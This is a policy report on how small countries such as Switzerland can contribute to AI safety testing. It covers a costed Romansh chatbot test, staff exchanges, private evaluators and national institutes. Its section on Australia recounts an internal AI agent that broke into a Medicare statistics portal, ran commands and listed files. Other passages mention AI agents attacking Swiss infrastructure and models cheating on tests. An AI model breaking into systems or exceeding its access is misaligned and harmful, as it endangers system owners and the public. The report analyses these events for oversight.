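Large institutes cannot cover every language. RealityTest, which AISI published in June 2026, checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when people ask, and it covers five languages. A country that writes tests in its own language needs native speakers, a lawyer and someone who can run the software. The tests give it results that no foreign institute is likely to produce, as Kenya's work on Kiswahili in the Network's joint exercises has shown.

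Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages, is a good example. It has only tens of thousands of speakers, so developers have little commercial reason to test their models in it. Switzerland has people who can do this testing. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version of the Swiss model, acknowledges the staff of Lia Rumantscha, the organisation that promotes the language.

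Law matters as well as language. Assisted suicide is legal in Switzerland unless the helper has selfish motives. If somebody asks a chatbot how to contact an assisted-dying organisation, a test written elsewhere might count any helpful answer as a failure, while a Swiss lawyer would consider the question lawful, though it still needs a careful reply. A foreign test would also probably leave out some local harms, such as forging a letter from a Swiss health insurer.

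The main danger is that a team translates an English test and does nothing more. The test may then measure the quality of the translation instead of the model. A small language community also has few qualified reviewers, and they may know each other so well that they miss the same problems.

### Five people test a chatbot in Romansh

Suppose a Swiss university wants to know whether a popular chatbot is more willing to help with crime when asked in Romansh than in English. Its team consists of two linguists who speak Romansh, a lawyer, an engineer and a statistician.

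The team prepares 500 requests. This is a normal size for this kind of test, since AISI describes asking a model hundreds of questions as a common way to assess it quickly. Four hundred of the requests are harmful, with 100 each on fraud, drugs, hacking and violence. The team takes 250 of these from public English collections and writes the other 150 about Swiss situations. The remaining 100 are harmless and show whether the chatbot can do ordinary tasks in Romansh at all.

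The engineer uses Inspect to send the chatbot every request five times in each language, which produces 5,000 answers. At 2,000 tokens each, the answers total 10 million tokens and cost $100, even at $10 per million tokens. An AI grader that reads 2,500 tokens per answer adds $125 at the same price.

Both linguists then separately judge the first answer to each request in each language, 1,000 answers in all, and settle disagreements with the lawyer. They judge the English answers too, because a strict Romansh reviewer and a lenient English one could create a false gap between the languages. The AI grader marks all 5,000 answers, and the team compares its marks with the linguists' on the 1,000 that the linguists judged. If the grader is too lenient in Romansh, the team can correct for this or ignore its marks.

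| Job | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write 150 new requests | 30 minutes each | 75 |
| Translate 500 requests and check the translations | 15 minutes each | 125 |
| Judge 1,000 answers twice | 4 minutes per judgement | 133 |
| Settle disagreements | 150 answers, 6 minutes each | 15 |
| Set up the software, read logs, analyse and write up | | 250 |
| **Total** | | **598** |

At CHF 70 an hour, the work would cost about CHF 42,000, far more than the computing. If the linguists do all the translating, checking and judging, they need about 129 hours each, or six to seven weeks at half-time.

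Now suppose that the linguists find 340 of the 400 answers to harmful requests acceptable in English (85%) and 308 in Romansh (77%). The 95% margins of error are ±3.5 and ±4.1 points. The team asked the same questions in both languages, so it can calculate the margin for the gap more precisely by looking only at the requests with different outcomes. Let *b* be the number that the chatbot handled acceptably only in English, *c* the number it handled acceptably only in Romansh, and *n* the total. The standard error of the gap is

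√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) ÷ *n*

With *b* = 52, *c* = 20 and *n* = 400, this comes to 0.021. The gap is 8 points, with a margin of ±4.1, so the chatbot is very probably less safe in Romansh. If the team had used different requests in each language, the margin would have been ±5.4.

The test is less precise for a single subject, such as fraud. Each subject has only 100 requests, which doubles the margin of error to about 8 points, so the team should not claim that results are worse for one kind of crime than another unless the gap is very large. The test could also easily miss a real overall gap of 3 points. The gap would have to be about 6 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

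If the chatbot answers 95 of the harmless requests properly in English but only 60 in Romansh, some of its apparent safety in Romansh may come from incompetence, as the Canadian team suspected of one model in Farsi.

These margins allow only for chance, not for poor translations or uneven reviewing. Romansh has five regional written forms besides the common standard, and a chatbot that refuses a request in the standard form might accept it in another. The team should publish its method, the test date, and the model's name and version, but give the most dangerous prompts and answers to the developer first.

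### Lending specialists

A country can also contribute experts to tests run by others. A cyber agency could lend an engineer to review a simulated network, and a public health laboratory could lend a biologist to judge whether a model's instructions would work. The host gets knowledge that AI engineers seldom have, and the specialists bring back an understanding of how the tests work.

Germany went furthest in contributing without an institute. Its cyber agency, the Federal Office for Information Security, did most of the government's work on AI security, according to Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security*. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) reported that a German institute opened around 1 September 2026. It began as what LawAI, a legal research organisation, calls a virtual institution, using existing capacity at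 the cyber agency and the network regulator.

Individual academics can also contribute to shared assessments. Antonio Krüger, who heads a German AI research centre, worked on the International AI Safety Report 2026 while his country still had no institute, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*. Public bodies in Norway, Poland and Nigeria helped to produce *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. These documents usefully review evidence or give advice, but they don't show what a particular model can do.

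Switzerland's cyber office has records of real attacks, which are more directly relevant to testing. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), the office's director, Florian Schütz, said in November 2026 that it had confirmed five attacks carried out with AI agents. Three were on critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded, though he reported no serious disruption. The agents searched for weaknesses on their own and adapted their methods to get around defences. With the victims' permission, the office could turn its records into realistic tasks for evaluators. A simulated network based on a real Swiss attack would answer one of the main criticisms of artificial ranges, that their designers decide where the weaknesses are.

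Small countries may find it hard to spare specialists. If an agency has three experts in industrial control systems and lends one out, it has only two left if an attack comes. Secrecy laws and foreign vetting rules can also keep a visitor away from the most interesting work. Short jobs that a specialist can do from home, such as timing a hacking task or reviewing transcripts, would often be more realistic than a year in London.

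### Paying into a shared research fund

A government with money but few experts can pay for research elsewhere. AISI runs the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems behave as intended. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects and said new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. If all of that went to the 60 projects, each would get £450,000 on average. Switzerland could fund one more project of that size for about 5 pence per resident.

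When the fund launched in 2025, its backers included Canada's institute, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. A government that joined would therefore share the cost with companies whose models the research is about. That is a reasonable way to raise money, but the government should ask who chooses the projects and whether a backer can delay publication.

Donating to the Alignment Project is probably the easiest contribution and the least useful to the donor country. Researchers normally publish their findings, so governments that pay nothing can read them too. The projects also don't test the models that the donor's hospitals or banks use, and a donation doesn't buy access to unreleased models. A government could get more for its money by paying its own universities to develop evaluation methods, as AISI did in Britain when it offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on the wider social risks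 of AI. The Alignment Project makes more sense for a country that has no strong research groups or wants to start a relationship with AISI.

### Agreements and staff exchanges

The agreement that Britain and Australia signed on 25 May 2026 is a good model of what a government can ask for. Under it, the two institutes share information about new abilities and risks, do joint research and develop better testing methods, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). They also support the Network's work. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the agreement will "open the door" to staff exchanges, which falls short of promising them.

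Neither government's account mentions access to models. According to AISI, Britain's April 2024 agreement with the United States included both model access and exchanges of experts. But the American institute could get access from companies in its own country, and AISI may have no right to pass on access that a company has given it. Australia has tried to solve this problem by dealing with a developer directly. Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation* reports a memorandum under which Anthropic will share information about its models' abilities and take part in joint safety evaluations. A US restriction could still interrupt this cooperation, as one interrupted AISI's access.

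Has a country with no institute ever signed such an agreement with AISI? Some have come close.

| Partner | Date | State of the partner's institute at the time |
|---|---|---|
| France | February 2024 | None yet; the partner was Inria, a public research institute |
| United States | April 2024 | Working |
| Canada | May 2024 | Funded but not yet open |
| Singapore | 2024 | Working |
| Australia | May 2026 | Still being set up |
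| Germany | June 2026 | Approved that month, opened around 1 September |

Canada, Australia and Germany had all decided to build an institute before they signed agreements with AISI. The German agreement, in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, names the new German institute, which had not yet opened. There seems to be no public case of a government signing with AISI without an institute or a plan for one.

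France is the more helpful precedent for Switzerland. AISI was willing to work with a French research institute that had relevant expertise, even though France had no dedicated testing body. ETH Zurich and EPFL could propose something similar, such as joint work on how a model's training affects its behaviour in tests, where Apertus would give them something to offer. They could build on the general science agreement that Switzerland and the UK signed in 2022, reported in Swissinfo's *Switzerland and UK sign major agreement on science and innovation*. DevelopmentAid's *Switzerland and the United Kingdom strengthen cooperation in science and innovation* does not list AI safety among the subjects of later ministerial talks, but the two governments could add it.

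An agreement like this works only if both sides put somebody in charge of it. If the smaller country has nobody who can read a technical briefing, or sends a different official to each meeting, it will get little from the exchange. A university partnership has another weakness, because AISI might share an unpublished method with ETH Zurich but would be unlikely to give a university confidential findings about how much a model can help someone make biological weapons.

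### Hiring private evaluators

Governments can also pay outside organizations for evaluation work. AISI hired SpecterOps to build its cyber ranges and asked METR to review its July incident. A ministry could hire a similar organization to test an AI assistant that its tax office plans to use, with the ministry's own forms and in its own languages. The ministry would supply the questions, and the contractor's engineers would run the tests on the contractor's secure computers.

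Britain has many firms that check AI systems for other organisations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a figure of 12,500 jobs in this AI assurance industry. They propose that AISI help set requirements for evaluators of critical systems and that Britain's accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. Certification would also help foreign governments, because a ministry with no AI engineers has trouble judging whether an evaluator is competent or merely persuasive.

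Without certification, the ministry has to rely on the contract for some of the same assurance. The contract should require the firm to state the exact model version, the token limit and the number of attempts, and to hand over all transcripts, including those of failed runs. The ministry can then pay a university to check a sample. It should also ask whether the firm works for the model's developer, since an evaluator may be reluctant to embarrass a large client.

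Paying for an evaluation does not give a small country access to unreleased models, however. Some private evaluators see models before release, but under their own agreements with the developers, and they may not be free to share their findings with another client. An American firm would also have to follow any US restriction on sharing information with foreigners. There is no well-known case of a government without an institute hiring a firm to test an unreleased frontier model.

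### What none of these contributions provides

Switzerland's experience with Mythos in the spring of 2026 shows how much early access matters. The country's cyber agency had too few technical details to assess the model fully, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss bankers wary, but not spooked by Mythos AI threat*. It suspected that marketing had influenced some of the more dramatic claims, and it said AI in general was speeding up existing threats more than creating new ones. That was a sensible response to a company's unverified statements, but AISI could check the claims itself because it had access to the model. The Alps supercomputer and 70 professors could not have given the Swiss agency that access.

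Classified knowledge is equally hard to get. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI's agreements with developers allow it to test models in classified environments, and that companies give it versions with weaker safeguards. Testers who know which methods a hostile state is using can check whether a model would help with them. A university cannot do this from public sources, and a foreign government will normally share such secrets only with close allies. This puts neutral Switzerland at a disadvantage compared with Australia, which is in an intelligence alliance with Britain and the United States.

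The Swiss cyber office has secrets of its own to trade. Britain and the United States would presumably like to know how AI agents got into two pieces of Swiss infrastructure. In return, the office could ask for a confidential briefing on models that might make such attacks easier. This would be a narrow exchange between two cyber agencies that already know how to handle such material, and neither side would have to share a model.

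Switzerland will host an international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Lawmakers from all six groups in its parliament have urged the government to use the summit to push for minimum international standards on extreme AI risks. The government could also ask developers to tell a national cyber agency before release if a new model is much better at hacking than the last one, even if they share nothing else about it. This would help every country without an institute.

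## Whether a small country should build its own institute

A Swiss institute would give the government staff to test models, but it would not guarantee early access to the next model like Mythos. Small countries therefore have better reasons to hire experts than to build a laboratory, and a unit of about five people could meet many of their needs. Singapore and Australia went further, with good results so far. India announced an institute in January 2025 but had not formally set it up by October 2026, while New Zealand was still debating whether it needed an AI office.

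### Checking models for local use

Rudra Chaudhuri, of the Indian initiative Global Innovation Square, argued in the Hindustan Times in September 2026 that India should have a national institute. He wrote that no Indian body works solely on testing models for Indian users, so officials have nobody independent to ask whether a model is safe in Indian languages.

A university could answer that question for one model. The hypothetical test of a chatbot in Romansh needed 598 hours of work. But developers keep releasing new models, so somebody has to keep repeating the test. Writing and translating the requests took 200 of those hours, and the team could reuse them, so each later test would take at most 398. Testing ten models in a year would take

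598 + 9 × 398 = 4,180 hours

or the working time of two to three people. A one-off research grant would not pay for this year after year, so the country does need permanent funding for it, but not a whole institute.

Chaudhuri's argument is more persuasive for the armed forces, which are considering AI for uses ranging from payroll to targeting. He argues that the company selling a system that may inform the use of force should not be the only one to vet it. A defence ministry cannot easily give secret targeting data to a university or a foreign contractor, so it needs security-cleared testers of its own. But they could work inside the ministry, and they would not need a special arrangement for early access, because the ministry can make testing a condition of the purchase.

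### Following other people's standards

Chaudhuri also fears that India will have to follow rules that others write. He names a US-led initiative called Pax Silica, a UN dialogue on AI governance, a Chinese-led cooperation organisation and, potentially, the frontier companies. India has a voice in most of these forums, but he argues that its voice carries little weight without evidence.

He is probably right, but a much smaller team can supply the evidence, as Kenya's did for the Network's joint tests. A small country will also adopt most of its standards from abroad whatever it builds, so it would do better to concentrate on the few where it knows something others don't, such as how to test a model in its own languages.

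A government also needs experts to understand what other institutes publish. On reading that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run, someone who had worked on such tests would ask whether anybody was defending the simulated network and how many tokens the model could use. Without such advice, a minister might conclude that no network was safe.

Reading reports takes only a few people, and a cyber agency or university may already employ them. But a badly designed test is hard to spot for someone who has never built one, so these staff should spend some of their time running tests on public models.

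### How Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion

Another argument for an institute is that a government without one may learn too late that an AI agent has entered its systems. Australia's experience is a good test of this. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

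OpenAI told the agency that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. The agent read parts of the program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. It was an internal agent and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
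|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff found the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard | 92 |
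| 23 September | The public learned of it | 96 |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days that passed before the Australian institute heard. It then emailed a generic inbox that staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The email did not go to Services Australia's security centre, which worked around the clock.

Australia had a working institute by early July, but that did not ensure an early warning. OpenAI wrote to the agency whose server its agent had entered, and the institute found out nine days after that.

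A legal duty to report would have helped more. If Australian law had required OpenAI to notify the government within three days of discovering the intrusion, the email would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days sooner. But the first 54 days would still have passed, because OpenAI found the intrusion only through a retrospective review of billions of runs. Only better monitoring, by OpenAI or by Services Australia, could have shortened that delay.

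Ordinary pre-release testing would probably not have prevented the intrusion either, because institutes usually receive a model when it is nearly finished, and this agent ran on an experimental one. Even though Britain has AISI, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called a similar breach there likely, "if not inevitable", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Says an OpenAI Medicare-Style Breach Is Likely* (2026).

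An institute may be more useful after an incident. Australia's institute joined the country's cyber agencies in a rapid review of the intrusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the institute contributed.

### Access, duplicate tests and scarce experts

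A new institute might never get access to an unreleased model. AISI had three years of experience and a close alliance, but it was not given Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and a newcomer is unlikely to be treated better.

How much this matters depends on what the government wants to do. In May 2026 Australia told its agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected" and should fix basic security first, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The advice was about using such models for defence, but some of the reasoning also applies to testing them. A hospital should patch its servers whether or not its government has tested the latest model. Early access would mainly help the government judge how urgent the patching is.

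Developers also have reason to object to more institutes, which would add to their work. When OpenAI worked with AISI on biological safeguards in 2025, the two met roughly every week. If 20 countries wanted the same, the company would have about 20 meetings a week, and perhaps one institute would ask for a model without filters while another asked for the released version. The concern is reasonable but mostly hypothetical, because few institutes test models before release and most depend on the developer's consent. Governments could also avoid much of the duplication by accepting one another's results.

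The shortage of experts is a more serious objection. Suppose three small countries each employ seven testers to cover hacking, biology and loss of human control. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for a team of seven that builds its own tasks.

| Arrangement | Models tested per year for all three risks |
|---|---|
| Three institutes, each covering every risk | 0 |
| Three institutes, each covering one risk and sharing the results | 19 |
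| One shared institute with 21 testers | 26 |

If the three countries worked separately, each team would spend nearly all its time on preparation. A shared institute would be the most productive option because it would need only one secure test environment. Dividing the risks among three national institutes would achieve almost three-quarters as much, and each country would keep seven experts whom its own ministers could call. This division would work only if the three governments trusted one another's tests and developers gave their models to all three institutes.

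Both kinds of cooperation take time to negotiate. If a country wants to know by next month whether a chatbot is safe for its tax office, it cannot wait for its neighbours to agree on where to put a laboratory.

### Singapore

Singapore has about six million people, and its institute has gained more influence than those of many larger countries. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, puts the institute's budget at about A$11 million a year, roughly as much per resident as Britain spends on AISI.

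In September 2026 OpenAI highlighted the institute in an article about building AI safety standards. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, called this "encouraging", CNA reported. A company's praise is weak evidence of influence, since companies tend to praise bodies they find easy to work with. Singapore's leading role in the Network's joint tests is better evidence, because other countries' teams judged the answers Singapore had generated. But its influence did not get it access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic withheld from every organisation outside the United States.

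Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed the September joint statement on frontier AI, but the institute's role has not changed in any obvious way since. Other countries would find the institute's success hard to repeat, because Singapore already had a research centre to build on and began testing when few other governments did. A country that started in 2027 would have to offer something the existing institutes lacked, such as expertise in a language or an industry they did not cover.

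### Australia

Australia set up its institute quickly. The industry minister, Tim Ayres (2025), announced it in November 2025. By early July 2026, Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, had told a forum in Sydney that the institute was testing frontier models "in its first month of operations". He named Kate Conroy as its head and said the team included people who had worked at AISI and Google DeepMind.

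Charlton did not say whether Australia's AI Safety Institute had received any models before their release. Its account of its work covers the Network's joint tests and the institute's agreements with developers, but mentions no test of an unreleased model.

The budget is small for a country of about 28 million people. ADM+S puts it at A$29.4 million over four years, or about £3.8 million a year at the exchange rate implied by its figure for AISI. The institute therefore relies heavily on partners. It has its own technical staff and works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency, and with CSIRO, the national science agency, on how people can oversee capable AI systems. With the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, it has studied what can go wrong when many agents interact, even if each one follows its instructions.

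The Medicare intrusion changed its prospects. White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament. Mayger (2026) reported in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a regulator on 10 November with the power to impose "significant penalties" on AI companies. The government also accepted all the rapid review's recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time.

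The plan would require frontier companies to control security throughout development, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluation of their models. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's summary, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the regulator would enforce the rules and the institute would provide the technical expertise. But the government has not yet published a bill, said which models the law would cover or set a starting date. Information Age expects the legislation in 2027.

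If parliament passes such a law, the Australian institute could gain the support of a regulator that can compel companies to allow tests, which AISI lacks. A company could threaten to leave because Australia's market is far smaller than the EU's. However, OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre near Sydney, so it has reason to stay on good terms with Australia. The law still could not overrule an American order to keep a model inside the United States.

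Albanese could have proposed a regulator without an institute, and the intrusion probably did more to persuade him than any test did. But the regulator will need people who can judge an evaluation, and Australia had already begun to hire them.

### India

India shows how long an institute can take to set up, even in a large country with plenty of engineers to hire. The ministry of electronics and information technology announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. It planned a "hub and spokes" arrangement, with a central office linked to companies and research institutions around the country. In May 2026 it was still advertising for a director, according to Chaudhuri.

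Later accounts of the status of India's institute conflict. Shinde (2026), in *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test*, wrote on 23 September that the government had "established" it. Two weeks later Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, described it as not yet formally constituted, according to Ayush (2026), in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*. Shrivastava is the better authority because his organisation is responsible for the institute. The accounts could both be partly right if the research network exists but its central office does not.

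Research has gone ahead in the meantime. Shrivastava said 13 projects on safe and trusted AI were already in place. But Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". Chaudhuri writes that work on Indian benchmarks is under way, but that their usefulness will depend on having an institution able to test against them.

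Australia had an institute testing models within about eight months of announcing it, while India had not formally established one after 20 months. The Australian institute is part of an existing department and could start with a few people and some partners. India's more ambitious design may turn out better, but for nearly two years its ministries had no institute to ask when they needed an independent test.

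### New Zealand

New Zealand has just over five million people, close to the population of the imaginary country in the earlier estimates. It has no institute, does not belong to the Network, and was not an original signatory of the September 2026 joint statement. Calls for a national Office of AI grew in July after Australia announced a similar agency, as Tukaki reported in *Calls Grow for New Zealand to Establish a National Office of AI* (2026).

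New Zealand's opposition Labour Party promised an AI office during the 2026 election campaign, along with an online safety regulator and new copyright rules (RNZ, *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected*, 2026). The following week, several academics called for a national office or institute. Andrew Lensen of Victoria University of Wellington wanted one that would "oversee and govern the use of AI in New Zealand" (quoted in Tribe, *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, 2026).

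That is a much broader job than testing models. An office could coordinate policy for years without employing anyone who had run an evaluation. The academics also disagreed about priorities. Mitchell (2026) reports in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* that Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury, warned against centring the discussion on frontier models when sexualised deepfakes were already harming people.

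David Seymour, leader of the ACT party, doubted that New Zealand could influence how other countries regulate the AI industry. He thought the country's "best play" was to be a "fast follower", according to the Otago Daily Times' *AI enters election campaign arena*. He agreed, though, that somebody in government should be in charge of AI policy.

It makes sense for New Zealand to follow other governments' lead on most rules for frontier models, since no developer is likely to redesign a model for five million people. But someone has to decide whose lead to follow, and the EU and the United States want different rules. New Zealand also can't count on anyone else to test how chatbots behave in te reo Māori, the Māori language, or to find an AI agent in its own health portal.

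As of early October, neither Labour's promise nor Seymour's remark had led to an office. New Zealand could begin by asking Australia to include it in joint work. Australia would gain testers who know te reo Māori, and New Zealand would have people nearby to consult about an incident.

### A small unit that reads, commissions and relays

Instead of a full institute, a government could set up a unit of about five people inside its cyber agency or science ministry. Two could be engineers who know how to run tests. A third could read what AISI, CAISI, the EU's AI Office and private evaluators publish, and the other two could manage contracts and pass on warnings. Even if all five earned AISI's top technical salary, their pay would total £725,000 a year.

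When AISI published a result, the unit would check which version of the model AISI had tested, how many attempts the model had made and how many tokens it could use. The unit would then tell hospitals, banks and ministries what to do, in their own language and on the same day if necessary. Businesses are unlikely to work out what to do from a technical report. In Australia, the National AI Centre, which is separate from the institute, already turns the institute's findings into practical guidance.

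The unit would pay others for most new tests. At the CHF 70 an hour assumed for the Romansh test, ten such tests a year would cost about CHF 290,000 in labour. Paying the same university every year would give it a reason to keep its reviewers and software. For defence systems, the unit's engineers could help the ministry's own testers without taking over their work.

The unit's cheapest job would be to give every frontier developer an emergency contact that is staffed at night, and to make sure other agencies know about it. In the Medicare case, this could have saved up to nine days. It could not have shortened the 83 days before OpenAI wrote, so the unit would work better alongside a law on reporting incidents.

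No published study seems to compare small units with full institutes, so the evidence for such a unit is indirect. Canada's small ministry office relies on two existing bodies for research, and Germany began with what its cyber agency and network regulator already had. Kenya's four contributors produced original tasks and useful results in Kiswahili. Australia's institute is larger and tests models itself, but its modest budget and many partners make it the closest working example. None of these has a long enough record to show that it prevented harm.

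The unit would also depend on other organisations' access to unreleased models. A government that wanted its own warning about a model before release would still need either a full institute and a cooperative developer, or a share in someone else's institute.

A country could expand the unit later if it passed a law that required evaluations, or if the unit became so good at one kind of test that developers wanted its help. Until then, the government should not cut the two engineers to save money. Without them, the unit could not tell whether a contractor had set the token limit too low or a model had cheated, and it might pass on a falsely reassuring result.
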